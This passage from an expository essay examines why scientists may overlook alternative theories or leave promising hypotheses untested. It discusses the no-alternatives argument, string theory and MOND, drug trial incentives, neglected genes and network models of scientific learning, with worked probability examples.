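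Stanford admits that it is hard to weigh these changes against helpful ones, such as the greater diversity of scientists today. He concludes that modern communities are more vulnerable to unconceived alternatives than earlier ones, even though they are almost certainly better at testing the theories they have. His case is strongest for ideas that need a team or a laboratory from the start. It is less clear which effect is larger for ideas that one person can develop with pencil and paper.

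He recommends funding more scientists without tying the money to a project, and offering more prizes for results, while keeping ordinary grants. He accepts that this would also pay for more research that goes nowhere.

### Two experiments on reviewers

Stanford supports his argument with two experiments on how reviewers judge papers. In 1977 the psychologist Michael Mahoney reported an experiment in which he gave referees manuscripts with the same procedure but different results. Referees were more likely to recommend a manuscript if it agreed with the theory he presumed they held, and they also rated its methods, data presentation and contribution to science more highly. In 2000 Resch, Ernst and Garrow published a randomised trial in which reviewers assessed invented studies of medical treatments. The reviewers rated studies that supported a conventional treatment above those that supported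 an unorthodox one, even when the evidence was equally strong.

Some of this difference could be reasonable. Suppose a reviewer gives a conventional treatment a 50% chance of working and an unorthodox one a 1% chance. For each treatment, a study whose results are ten times as likely if the treatment works as if it doesn't would raise these probabilities to 91% and 9%. The reviewer should believe the first study's conclusion and doubt the second's. But these different starting probabilities can't justify giving lower marks to the methods, as Mahoney's referees did, because the methods were the same.

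The experiments are good evidence that reviewers can mistake research they disagree with for bad research. They are less informative about Stanford's larger claim. Both concern publication decisions in psychology and medicine, and the reviewers of a physics grant might behave differently. Neither compares reviewers from different periods, so neither can show that science has become more conservative. Both also concern ideas that somebody had already written down. Biased reviewers can cause an alternative to be neglected, but they affect unconceived alternatives only if researchers learn to stop looking for them.

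### What a failed search can show

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, start from the same situation, in which scientists know of no serious rival to a theory H, and draw a more hopeful conclusion. If scientists have searched long and hard for alternatives without finding one, there are probably few to find. If there are few, H is more likely to be right. Their proof uses four variables:

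| Variable | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| *T* | Whether H agrees with all observations, past and future |
| *F* | Whether scientists have failed to find an alternative to H |
| *Y* | How many alternatives meet the theoretical requirements, fit the existing data and make distinguishable predictions for some set of future experiments |
| *D* | How hard it is to find an alternative, given the problem, the scientists' abilities and their resources |

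The proof also needs five conditions:

1. For someone who already knew how many alternatives there are, learning that the search had failed would make no difference to the probability that H is right.
2. The number of alternatives is independent of the difficulty of finding one.
3. Extra alternatives never make a failed search more likely, and extra difficulty never makes it less likely.
4. Extra alternatives never make H more likely to be right.
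5. There are at least two possible numbers of alternatives for which the smaller number makes H more likely to be right and also, at some level of difficulty, makes a failed search more likely.

These imply that P(H is right | the search failed) is greater than P(H is right). This holds even for someone who suspects there are infinitely many alternatives, as long as they aren't certain.

Suppose a hypothesis H has either one alternative or nine, with equal probability. H has a 1/2 chance of being right if it has one alternative and a 1/10 chance if it has nine, so its probability starts at 0.30. Suppose also that a search for alternatives has a 20% chance of finding each existing one. It would miss a single alternative 80% of the time but all nine only 13% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the probability that there is just one alternative rises from 0.50 to 0.86, and the probability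 that H is right rises to 0.44.

The result depends on how good the search was. If it had only a 1% chance of finding each alternative, its failure would raise the probability of H from 0.30 to just 0.31. Scientists usually don't know whether the chance was 20% or 1%. If they think the two are equally likely, finding nothing raises the probability of H to 0.35, but it also raises the probability that the problem is the hard kind, with the 1% chance, from 0.50 to 0.67. Dawid and colleagues recognise this difficulty, and say that the argument is significant only if the failed search supports H more than it supports the idea that the problem is too hard for current science. In their summary for Oxford University Press's blog, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger add that scientists can't tell from the argument alone how much more probable the theory becomes, and that the gain may be negligible.

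Condition 2 looks doubtful, since a problem with few solutions may also be a hard one. But *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) proves a more general version of the theorem without this condition. Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s no alternatives argument*, objects that the proof begs the question, because it can convince an empiricist only if they already accept that something other than a theory's predictions can confirm the theory. Others have questioned whether anyone would hold the initial beliefs that make the argument significant. Dawid, in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, answers that such beliefs are plausible in a field with past successes.

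The argument also concerns only whether a theory agrees with observations, not whether it is true. Dawid and colleagues count theories with identical predictions as one theory, so they treat Bohm's version of quantum mechanics and the Copenhagen version as the same. A failed search for rivals therefore could not show which of those two to believe.

### The case of string theory

Dawid developed this reasoning to explain why many physicists trust string theory, which replaces pointlike particles with tiny vibrating strings and aims to describe gravity together with the other forces. The effects that would distinguish it are probably many orders of magnitude beyond present experiments, so its supporters can't base their confidence on successful predictions.

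Dawid offers three arguments on their behalf, which he restates in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017). The first is that physicists have looked hard for alternatives and found none. The second is that the theory has explained things it was not designed to explain. Physicists first used strings to describe the strong nuclear force, and later noticed that the equations included a particle that could carry gravity. The third is that earlier theories in the same field with this kind of support have tended to succeed. De Baerdemaeker and Dawid, in *MOND and meta-empirical theory assessment*, say that none of the three is strong alone. For example, scientists might have failed to find alternatives only because they weren't capable of it, but then one would not expect theories without known alternatives to have such a good record.

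That record includes an important success. From the 1980s, particle physicists believed that only some form of the Higgs mechanism could account for their data, and the Large Hadron Collider found a Higgs particle in 2012. Physicists used similar reasoning to support low-energy supersymmetry, because it promised to explain a suspicious coincidence among the constants of particle physics, but De Baerdemaeker and Dawid count this as a case in which the reasoning did not work. Judging how reliable the argument is would require a fair count of successes and failures. Oriti (2017), in *No alternative to proliferation*, points out that such a count is very hard even for professional historians, and that it is easy to pick only the convenient cases.

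The American physicist Lee Smolin explains string theory's lack of rivals differently. In his 2006 book *The Trouble with Physics*, he argued that departments preferred to hire string theorists and funders preferred to support them, so young physicists who wanted a career had good reason not to work on anything else. Smolin works on a rival theory, loop quantum gravity, so he has a stake in this, as string theorists do. If he is right about the hiring, the failure to find better alternatives is weak evidence of how many exist. In the proof, this would count as a high value of *D*, since *D* includes the resources available for the search.

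Oriti, who also works on quantum gravity, goes further and denies that string theory lacks rivals. He says that there are several approaches to quantum gravity, at different stages of development, and that every field contains more competing ideas than its majority view suggests. He thinks that physicists who say there is no alternative usually mean that none is as well developed. How far a theory has developed depends on how many people have worked on it, so he suggests comparing its progress with the time, people and money it has received.

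Part of this disagreement is about what a theory must do to count as a rival. String theory has rivals as a quantum theory of gravity, but most of them drop out if the theory must also unify gravity with the other forces. Oriti doesn't think a theory of quantum gravity has to do this, and he warns that anyone can create a "no alternatives" situation by adding enough requirements. The no-alternatives argument needs a reason to believe that the right theory meets the requirements. Earlier successes in unifying forces are some reason to expect another, but they don't show that gravity must follow the same pattern.

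Oriti also complains that the argument reinforces the existing consensus. Physicists judge the alternatives unpromising, few people work on them, and the lack of progress then becomes a further reason to trust the favourite. He prefers a "principle of proliferation", under which scientists should develop as many alternatives to the dominant theory as they can and test them against one another. An alternative can suggest an experiment that nobody would otherwise have thought of, or show that a small discrepancy is important. Individual physicists may still defend their favourite theories stubbornly, as long as the community keeps developing others.

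This is good advice for quantum gravity, where experiments can't yet eliminate hypotheses and employing a theorist costs little. But as a general rule, it sets no limit on how many alternatives to pursue. Each new one needs someone to work on it, and in some cases in Kitcher's model, a small community should put everyone on its best hypothesis.

### No alternatives to MOND, or to dark matter?

MOND's supporters have argued for it in a similar way, even though most cosmologists accept a well-developed rival, dark matter. De Baerdemaeker and Dawid reconstruct two versions of their argument. In one, dark matter is unscientific because no observation could refute it, which leaves MOND as the only scientific theory of galaxies. In the other, dark matter can reproduce the regularities in galaxies only if researchers adjust their simulations to fit, so only MOND explains them.

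Both versions exclude dark matter by adding a requirement, and De Baerdemaeker and Dawid ask why anyone should expect the right theory to meet it. Dark matter is hard to refute today because physicists don't know what it consists of, but a fully worked-out theory of it would make definite predictions. The regularities in galaxies also may not follow from one short formula. They might emerge from a complicated history that physicists can trace only by simulation, and being less elegant would not make such an explanation less likely to be true.

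This reply is convincing, and it also applies to string theory. If MOND's supporters have to show that the right theory will explain galaxies simply, string theorists have to show that the right theory will unify the forces.

De Baerdemaeker and Dawid also consider MOND's successful predictions. On their account, a theory's success in predicting something it was not designed to explain suggests that few unconceived alternatives exist. But dark matter is an alternative already conceived, so they conclude that making its predictions in advance gives MOND no extra advantage over dark matter. They still regard the agreement between those predictions and the data as the best argument for MOND.

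A no-alternatives argument for dark matter is arguably sound in principle. If no change to the laws of motion or gravity could explain the observations, dark matter must exist. The argument's strength depends on how well physicists have shown that no such change could work. The failure of MOND alone doesn't show this. Few people have tried to develop other changes, so the absence of a successful one is weaker evidence than the number of working cosmologists might suggest. Observations of the Bullet Cluster and the microwave background are more persuasive, because they create difficulties for a wide range of theories without dark matter, including ones nobody has written down.

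### How many people were looking?

Dellsén's *Realism and the Absence of Rivals* gives a formula that can accommodate both Stanford's worry and Dawid's hope. It concerns rivals that the present evidence supports as well as it supports the accepted theory. "Plausibility" (*p*) is the proportion of theories in some group that have no such rival. "Sensitivity" (*s*) is the proportion of theories with such a rival for which scientists have found one.

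The formula follows from counting. A proportion *p* of the theories have no rival, so nobody can have found one. A proportion (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*) have a rival that scientists have missed. Among the theories for which nobody has found a rival, the proportion that really have none is therefore:

*p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)]

Suppose that only a fifth of theories have no equally good rival, which is the kind of figure Stanford's history might suggest.

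| Sensitivity (*s*) | Share of theories without a known rival that really have none |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 71% |

Not finding a rival to a theory is strong evidence that none exists if scientists would usually have found one, even when most theories have rivals. It is no evidence if nobody looked. How well the evidence supports a theory therefore depends partly on who was looking for rivals and how free they were to look.

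Dellsén says sensitivity depends on how hard it is to imagine theories about the subject, how willing scientists are to consider alternatives, how large and skilled the community is, and how much time it has had. He uses these factors to argue that many current theories are safer than the ones in Stanford's examples. Fresnel proposed in 1818 that light is a wave in a material ether, and Maxwell put forward a rival account of the ether 37 years later, in 1855. Physicists have considered the photon theory of light since 1905, and there are far more physicists now. The number of physics papers has doubled roughly every 10 to 15 years.

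Dellsén concedes that Newton's mechanics is an exception, because a fairly large community accepted it for a long time and it still turned out to have a rival. He thinks such exceptions are rare, and that we should expect a few from a method that is only meant to give probabilities. But not many theories have lasted as long as Newton's, so there are few cases from which to judge how rare the exceptions are. Newton's was also the most successful physical theory of its time, and Stanford's argument is mainly about fundamental theories of that kind.

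Dellsén thinks the growth of professional science has made the scientific community more sensitive to rivals, because professionals are more numerous and better trained, but Stanford thinks it has made scientists less free to search for radical alternatives. Both effects could be real, and which is stronger depends on how many people look for rivals.

Suppose everyone who seriously looks for a rival to a theory has a 1% chance of finding one if it exists. A community of 100 physicists who all look would have a 63% chance of finding it. A community of 10,000 in which only ten people look would have a 10% chance. If *p* is 0.2 again, the absence of a known rival raises the probability that none exists to 41% in the small community, but only to 22% in the large one. Even these figures are too high if the searchers all had the same training, because they would tend to overlook the same ideas.

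Dellsén cites a 2002 survey in which around 90% of scientists agreed that they should consider new theories, even ones that contradict their own work. This is weak evidence about how many search for new theories, since a scientist can sincerely agree and still never have time to look for one.

Neglect also reduces sensitivity, because until someone works out what a rival predicts, other scientists will keep saying that the accepted theory has no serious rival. Physicists who believed von Neumann's proof thought that searching for a theory like de Broglie's was hopeless, so their failure to find one was almost no evidence about whether it was possible.

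For string theory, *s* depends on how many physicists have had the time and freedom to develop an alternative, and for how long. Dawid's argument could be quite strong if thousands had tried and failed, but it would be weak if, as Smolin contends, most of those who might have tried could not have found a job.

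## Do money and attention leave testable hypotheses untested?

Most of the data on neglected hypotheses come from medicine and biology, where economists and sociologists can use public databases of clinical trials, genes and grants. Neglect is harder to measure in physics. For example, it is very hard to count the physicists who would have developed a rival to string theory if they could have found a job. The data from medicine and biology therefore bear on physics only by analogy. Theorists don't patent theories of gravity, and they don't have to follow patients for ten years. But physicists also need grants and jobs, and they too may avoid questions that take decades to answer.

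### Drugs that take too long to test

A company that wants to sell a new cancer drug usually has to show that it helps patients live longer. This takes much less time if most patients would otherwise die within a year than if most would live another ten. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, describe two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. A company paid for a three-year trial of a treatment for cancer that had spread. The US National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial of a treatment for early-stage cancer.

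A US patent lasts 20 years from the date of filing. Drug companies file as soon as they have invented a drug, in case a competitor files first, so the patent runs down during the trials. If a drug reaches the market *t* years after its invention, the patent covers a share 1 − δ^(20 − *t*) of its useful life, where δ is the value of a year of sales relative to the year before. δ is less than one because people prefer money sooner and because a better drug may come along. Companies may also be more impatient than society, which further lowers the value of a distant monopoly. The table sets δ to 0.95 and assumes the impatient company discounts each year by another 5%.

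| Years from invention to market | Patent's value to a patient company, as a share of the drug's useful life | The same for an impatient company |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58% | 36% |
| 10 | 40% | 20% |
| 18 | 10% | 4% |
| 20 | 0% | 0% |

US law reduces this problem by restoring some of the patent time lost in trials, up to five years. But a company still has a reason to prefer the three-year project even if the 18-year one would do patients more good.

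To find out whether companies behave this way, Budish and colleagues matched records of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with patients' survival rates. They divided cancers into 201 groups by organ and by how far the cancer had spread. Nearly 12,000 trials were for cancers that had spread to distant parts of the body, which have a five-year survival rate of about 10%. About 6,000 were for cancers that had not spread, which have a rate of about 70%, and only about 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Across the 201 groups, a survival rate ten percentage points higher was associated with 8.7% fewer trials.

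This pattern could also arise because early cancers may be harder to research or their patients less eager for new drugs. Budish and colleagues tested this explanation with leukaemias and lymphomas, blood cancers for which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often accepts a surrogate endpoint. This is a measurement, such as a blood cell count, that changes sooner than survival and should predict it, so trials can be short even when patients live for a long time. If early cancers were harder to research, blood cancers with high survival rates should also have few trials, but they don't. Blood cancers that kill quickly get about as many trials as other cancers that kill quickly, so blood cancers don't seem to be easier to research in general.

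However, a sensible public funder would also prefer quick trials. Budish and colleagues compared public and private funding and found that both fall as survival rises, but private funding falls faster. A survival rate ten points higher was associated with 8.6% fewer publicly funded trials and a further drop of 4.4% for privately funded ones. About half of the trials did not name a funder, so this comparison is less certain than the first.

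*Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs* claims to contradict these findings. It reports that companies mainly sponsor trials for breast, lung, prostate and bowel cancer, and that three of these have high survival rates even at a fairly advanced stage. But these cancers are also very common, so they offer large markets. Budish and colleagues allowed for the number of patients and found the same pattern when they compared different stages of the same cancer.

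### What the delay may have cost

Budish and colleagues also estimated how many years of life were at stake:

1. Survival improved more for blood cancers than for others between 1973 and 2003. If the others had kept pace, their five-year survival rates in 2003 would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average.
2. In their data, going from no patients surviving five years to all of them doing so adds 8.1 years of life per patient. A gain of 13.2 points therefore adds 8.1 × 0.132, or 1.07 years.
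3. Applying this method to each group of Americans diagnosed in 2003 gives a total of about 890,000 years of life.
4. At $100,000 per year of life, the loss comes to $89 billion.

The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from $7 billion to $172 billion. It also assumes that shorter trials explain why outcomes improved more for blood cancers. Even if it is right, it measures the benefit of faster trials, and some of that benefit would exist even if companies' incentives were perfect. Williams (2019) notes in *What inventions are we missing?* that the estimates are not direct evidence about the effect of patents, since impatient companies could produce the same pattern without them. She told MIT News that the finding "doesn't mean that the private firms are doing anything wrong", given their incentives.

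Wider use of surrogate endpoints would shorten more trials, but it relies on the auxiliary assumption that the surrogate predicts the outcome of interest, which can be false. *Surrogate endpoints for oncology drug approvals* (Brooks, Campone and colleagues, 2017) cites an analysis of 54 cancer drug approvals from 2008 to 2012. Two thirds relied on surrogates, and after a median of 4.4 years, later research had shown longer survival for only 14% of those. Some of the other drugs may also extend life, but a regulator who accepts a poor surrogate gets a quick result that doesn't show whether they do.

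Research to find a good surrogate benefits every company, so no single company gains enough to pay for it. The US government funded the Framingham Heart Study, which followed people for decades and identified high blood pressure and high cholesterol as risk factors for heart disease. Companies could then test heart drugs by measuring blood pressure and cholesterol instead of waiting for heart attacks. Gaia's public data similarly let researchers test MOND without paying to collect the data themselves.

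### Treatments that nobody can own

Some treatments would not give their developer a monopoly even if the trial were short. In Budish and colleagues' model, a company tests a treatment only if the expected profit covers the cost of the trial. Suppose a trial would cost $100 million, and an old, unpatentable compound has a 50% chance of working and would be worth $10 billion to patients if it did. The trial's expected value to society, net of its cost, is $4.9 billion. But if competitors could sell the compound as soon as the trial succeeded, they would drive the price down to the cost of making it, and the company that paid for the trial would lose its $100 million. The company would therefore not run the trial, even if the compound had a 90% chance of working.

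Exercise is an extreme case. Budish and colleagues point out that no company would pay for an expensive trial of whether a particular exercise pattern prevents heart disease, because anyone could use the result for free. Tamoxifen was already on sale as a cancer treatment when a publicly funded trial showed that it could also prevent breast cancer in people at high risk. Of the six products the FDA had approved for preventing cancer, two depended mainly on public money and the other four on surrogate endpoints.

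Even without a patent, a company can get exclusive sales rights from the FDA, for five years on a new drug and three on a new use of an existing one. This may be enough to justify a quick trial of a new compound, but exercise gets no such protection. Companies also have little reason to test whether patients could manage with less of a drug. *Cancer, Clinical Trials, and Canada* argues for more public funding partly because academic groups test ways to make treatment less toxic, less intensive and cheaper.

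Supporters of an untested remedy sometimes point out that nobody could make money from it. This can explain why there has been no trial, but it is no reason to think the remedy works. It does mean that the lack of a successful trial is very weak evidence against the remedy.

### The genes that everyone already studies

Profit can't explain all neglect, because academic scientists also concentrate on a few subjects. *Functionally Enigmatic Genes* calls the genes that scientists know almost nothing about the "ignorome", and examines whether they are obscure because of researchers' habits or the genes' unusual biology.

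In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) combined 36 sources of data on human protein-coding genes. They gave a computer model 430 facts about each gene, such as its length and how much protein cells make from it. They trained the model on 90% of the genes, then used it to predict how many papers scientists had published on each of the others. The predicted and actual rankings of genes by number of papers had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance. Fifteen of the 430 facts were enough to predict the rankings almost as well. Adding the number of papers on related genes in other species, such as mice and flies, raised the correlation to 0.87.

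Past research also affects which genes scientists study. The genes they had reported on by 1991 make up 16% of all genes but received 49% of the attention in 2015, about five times as much per gene as the others. Meanwhile, 27% of genes had never been the main subject of a paper.

The best defence of this pattern is that scientists study genes that are important and easy to work on, as Peirce's rule for allocating research effort would recommend. This is partly true, since the most studied genes are three to five times more likely than the least studied to show signs of importance, such as links to human traits. But they get about 13 times as much attention. This could be reasonable if each discovery about a gene makes the next one easier. If each additional study adds less than the last, attention should differ less between genes than their promise does. In Kitcher's example, a hypothesis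 twice as likely to succeed as its rival deserved only one and a half times as many researchers.

Difficulty is also a weaker reason for neglecting a gene than it used to be. The facts that predict how much attention a gene gets are mostly ones that made it easy to study with older methods, but data that could help scientists plan an experiment already exist for 83% of the genes without a paper of their own. One gene, C1orf106, had the second-strongest genetic link to ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, but nobody followed this up until shortly before Stoeger and colleagues published their study. Adding thousands of known gene-disease links to the model barely improved its predictions of how the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) distributes its money.

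*Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* reports that neglected genes often turn up in experiments that measure thousands of genes at once, but that researchers shift their focus to well-known genes when they write up the results. This can be a sensible choice for the researcher. *Improving Reproducibility and Candidate Selection in Transcriptomics Using Meta-analysis* notes that following up a gene can take years, and that choosing the wrong one can damage a career. Young physicists face a similar choice, but they have no complete list of neglected hypotheses like the one biologists have of neglected genes.

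### After a famous scientist dies

Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this idea in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* by studying eminent life scientists who died early. These deaths allow a test because they change who works in a field without changing the evidence for any theory. If evidence alone decided what people studied, a death would give newcomers no reason to enter the field.

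In the 2015 version of their study, Azoulay and colleagues examined the fields of 452 leading scientists who had died. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published far fewer papers in that field, while papers by everyone else rose by an average of 8.6%. The outsiders' papers drew on different earlier research, and an unusually large share of them became highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders seem reluctant to challenge a leading scientist who is still alive.

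Another possible explanation is that the field became less crowded. The collaborators' departure may have left more grants and undiscovered results for others, and in Kitcher's model people move to wherever they have the best chance of a prize. This explanation doesn't require anyone to have felt intimidated. But Azoulay and colleagues report that outsiders mostly stayed away from fields with intellectual and social barriers as well as a shortage of resources, which crowding alone would not explain.

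The 8.6% increase in papers by outsiders is also fairly small. It supports the idea that leading scientists keep some people out, but not Planck's suggestion that new ideas have to wait for leading scientists to die. Other scientists cited the new papers often, which is some evidence that outsiders had something worthwhile to add.

### When a field gets too big to read

Dellsén argues that more researchers should make a field better at finding alternatives, but they also produce more to read. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 90 million papers and argued that new ideas are less easily noticed as a field grows. *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, an essay by an immunologist, explains that one of Chu and Evans's measures was how far new papers penetrate a field, judged by their share of citations.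 Penetration fell as research became more intense.

According to the essay, the number of papers published each year in most disciplines has grown about 16-fold in fifty years. In a field that grew from 1,000 papers a year to 16,000, someone who reads 100 a year would go from reading one in 10 to one in 160. Researchers who can read so little of their field may well rely on the famous papers that they know their colleagues have read.

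It is hard to tell whether a field's size is itself the cause. Large fields are often old and may have fewer big discoveries left to make, in which case new papers would get less attention because they deserve less. Citations can't settle this, since they only measure what people noticed. But if Chu and Evans are right, hiring more physicists might not help a neglected theory of gravity, because most of them might never read about it.

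Artificial intelligence may be adding to the problem. Hao and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that scientists who use AI tools publish more, while the range of topics that scientists study narrows. One likely reason is that these tools work best where data are already plentiful, and neglected hypotheses usually lack data. Alternatively, ambitious scientists in popular fields may adopt new tools first and would have published more anyway. That could explain AI users' higher output, but it less obviously explains the narrowing.

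### Research nobody funded and research somebody stopped

Sociologists use the term "undone science" for research that campaigners or community groups want but that nobody has funded or finished. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) describes several cases, including a dispute about air pollution in Louisiana. People living beside refineries and chemical plants suspected the fumes were making them ill. Official monitors often sampled the air for 24 hours every sixth day, and the state's legal limits applied to averages over eight hours or a year. The residents used cheap samplers called buckets to collect air for a few minutes when the pollution seemed worst.

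In 2001 campaigners announced that one sample contained 29 times the legal limit for benzene. A state official objected to claims of this kind because a short sample can't be compared with a limit on an average. He had a point, because if the air held 29 times the limit for ten minutes and no benzene for the rest of an eight-hour period, the average would be 29 × 10/480, or about 60% of the limit. But averages can't show whether short bursts of pollution make people ill. Shell began its own monitoring in one town after residents reported high readings, but it too measured long-term averages.

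Research on short bursts went undone without anyone forbidding it, because the rules gave officials and companies no reason to collect the data. Frickel and colleagues describe a similar history in industrial chemistry. Companies spent a century developing products made with chlorine, so when campaigners called for a general phase-out in the 1990s, there were fewer alternatives than there might have been. One person involved, who did not support the phase-out, said people were "captives of our past". Pilot-wave theory and MOND are at a similar disadvantage.

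In other cases, opponents did deter research. Frickel and colleagues report interviews with 41 researchers at leading American universities, many of whom had avoided certain studies because they feared the reaction. Some who worked with animals said colleagues had received threatening letters and razor blades in the post, and one said he would not work with primates because he did not want to attract such people. Alcoholism researchers said it was hard to test whether some patients could learn to drink in moderation, because supporters of complete abstinence considered the idea taboo. The interviewers chose these fields to find a range of experiences, so the interviews cannot show how common such avoidance is.

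Different kinds of neglect need different remedies. More money could have paid for research on short bursts of pollution, but it would not protect a scientist from threats. Whether opposition to a test is evidence about its result depends on the motive. A company that blocks a test of its own product may expect a bad result, so its opposition is weak evidence that the result would be bad. People who object to experiments on primates are objecting to the method, so their opposition is not evidence about the result. They may also be right, since some experiments are too cruel to be justified by what scientists would learn.

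### Counting the proposals that nobody funded

All these studies have to infer neglect from what scientists did publish or test. Stuart Buck and Christopher Marcum suggest a more direct method in Issues in Science and Technology (2025). They want US government agencies to release at least the summaries and review scores of grant applications they reject. The NIH receives more than 50,000 research project applications a year, but the public can normally see only the successful ones.

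Buck and Marcum give the example of Alzheimer's research, where about half of the NIH's spending in 2022 went to projects that mentioned amyloids, the proteins that a leading hypothesis blames for the disease. Critics say that this hypothesis crowded out others. But the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many applications of each kind were rejected. Suppose the NIH received 1,000 applications and funded 200, of which 100 mentioned amyloids. If 500 of the applications mentioned them, the NIH funded 20% of each kind, and reviewers showed no preference. If only 250 did, it funded 40% of those and about 13% of the rest.

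The main objection to publishing grant applications is that competitors could steal the ideas. Buck and Marcum answer that a dated public record would help researchers prove they had an idea first, and that anonymous reviewers can already see the applications. Many applicants seem willing to take the risk. When the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, asked applicants to one of its funds for permission to publish, 137 of 172 agreed. But only 67 of 167 agreed in a similar Dutch trial, and those who refuse may differ from those who agree, so Buck and Marcum want agencies to publish applications by default.

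Even a complete record would leave out ideas that scientists never proposed because they expected to be turned down, a kind of caution that worries Stanford. A lower success rate would not prove bias, since the rejected proposals might have been worse. The cancer and gene studies show that effort doesn't follow promise alone, but this does not mean that the neglected hypotheses are true. The least studied genes are less likely to show signs of importance, and an untested drug may well be useless. An agency could learn more by funding a few rejected proposals chosen at random and comparing their results with those of the proposals its reviewers preferred.

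## Can researchers who follow their evidence still abandon the better theory?

Stigma, career worries and a shortage of money can all leave a hypothesis untested, but honest researchers who face none of these problems can still abandon the better of two options after a short run of bad luck. Once they stop using it, they stop collecting the evidence that would have shown them their mistake.

### Ten unlucky trials

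Suppose a doctor can treat a disease with method A, which she knows works half the time, or with a new method B. B works 51% of the time, but nobody knows this. She uses whichever method looks better.

She can describe her beliefs about B with a beta distribution, Beta(α, β), as if she had already seen α successes and β failures. Her estimate of B's success rate is then α/(α + β). Suppose she starts with Beta(2, 2), which gives an estimate of 0.5, and tries B on ten patients. If B works for *s* of them, her beliefs become Beta(2 + *s*, 12 − *s*) and her estimate becomes (2 + *s*)/14.

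Five successes leave the estimate at 0.5. Four successes lower it to 0.43, so she goes back to A. Although B is the better method, it will succeed four times or fewer in ten trials about 35% of the time. She learns nothing about B by treating more patients with A, so her estimate stays below 0.5 permanently.

If she overestimated B instead, she would tend to correct the mistake, because she would keep using B. Eight successes would raise her estimate to 0.71, which is far too high, but further results would bring it down towards 0.51.

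Four successes in ten is weak evidence against B. On the doctor's own beliefs, there is still a 29% chance that B works more than half the time. She has a good reason not to rely on B for her next patient, but dropping it also means she stops testing it. If she expects to treat thousands of patients, she would probably do better to test B for longer, because the later benefit could be many times larger than the small loss now. But if doctors share their results, each may prefer to leave the testing to someone else.

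### When sharing results makes things worse

Members of a group can pool their evidence, so a group may be less likely than one doctor to abandon the better option. The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal modelled such groups and found that, under mild assumptions, an infinitely long line of people who each see only their neighbours' results will settle on the better option. The group can fail to do so if everyone also watches the same few people, whom Bala and Goyal called a "royal family".

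The philosopher Kevin Zollman applied their model to scientists in 2007, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*. In his example, four researchers put the probability that a new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Only the last two think it is probably better, so only they try it. The treatment is in fact better, but each of their experiments has a 40% chance of pointing the wrong way, so there is a 16% chance that both do.

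Each misleading result multiplies the odds that the treatment is better by 0.4/0.6. If the four researchers share their results, even the most optimistic researcher's confidence in the treatment falls from 0.66 to 0.46, and nobody tries it again. If she had seen only her own result, her confidence would have fallen to 0.56 and she would have run another experiment.

Zollman then simulated larger groups. Method A works 50% of the time and B works 50.1% of the time, but the researchers know only that B's rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. Each researcher starts with a random degree of confidence in B. In every round, those who favour B try it 1,000 times, and everyone uses Bayes' theorem to update on their own results and those of the people they are in touch with. A simulation ends when everyone uses A or when everyone is more than 99.99% sure that B is better.

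He compared three networks, running 10,000 simulations for each group size. In a ring, each researcher shares results with two neighbours. A wheel is a ring in which one member also shares with everyone, and in a complete network everyone shares with everyone. The ring settled on B most often and the complete network least often, but the complete network was much faster. With ten researchers, the ring got it right about 97% of the time and the complete network about 89%.

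Zollman found the same trade-off when he tried every possible network of three to six researchers. With fewer links, unlucky results reach fewer researchers, so somebody usually keeps testing B and can later persuade the others to return to it. In groups of six, the complete network had four times as many researchers change methods after a disappointing round as the most reliable network did.

In 2010 Zollman published a version in which researchers, like the doctor, have beliefs described by beta distributions. The ring again did best, but stubbornness could serve the same purpose as the ring. Suppose two researchers both estimate B's success rate at 0.525, one with Beta(2.1, 1.9) and the other with Beta(210, 190). After four successes in ten trials, the first lowers the estimate to 0.44 and drops B, while the second, who is more stubborn, lowers it only to 0.52 and continues with B. In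 groups of very stubborn researchers, the complete network did best because a few bad results no longer persuaded everyone to drop B. But stubborn researchers in a ring often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds.

Zollman concluded that a community needs "transient diversity", meaning its members should disagree long enough to test both options properly, but not forever. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* likewise warns that measures to keep scientists divided can do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory.

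### How hard does the problem have to be?

Zollman (2007) says the ring beats the complete network however much the two methods differ. Rosenstock, Bruner and O’Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) reran his simulations with a wider range of parameter values and found that the ring's advantage often disappears. With ten researchers and 1,000 trials each per round, the advantage is less than two percentage points when B's success rate is 0.51, and zero when that rate is 0.525 or higher.

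This is because misleading results become rare. Of ten researchers, about five will start out favouring B, so the last column of the table shows what happens when five researchers pool their results.

| B's true success rate | Chance that 1,000 trials make B look worse than A | Chance that 5,000 pooled trials do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.501 | 46% | 44% |
| 0.51 | 25% | 8% |
| 0.525 | 5% | 0.02% |

At 0.501, pooling hardly helps, and it spreads the same bad luck to everyone. At 0.525, pooling almost guarantees the right answer.

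Large groups also gain less from isolation. With 100 researchers and B at 0.501, Rosenstock and colleagues found that the complete network settled on B 99.12% of the time and the ring 100% of the time, but the complete network took 20 rounds on average and the ring took 1,977. Smaller batches of trials increase the ring's advantage, because short runs of data are more often misleading. Rosenstock and colleagues never found a case in which the complete network was more reliable than the ring.

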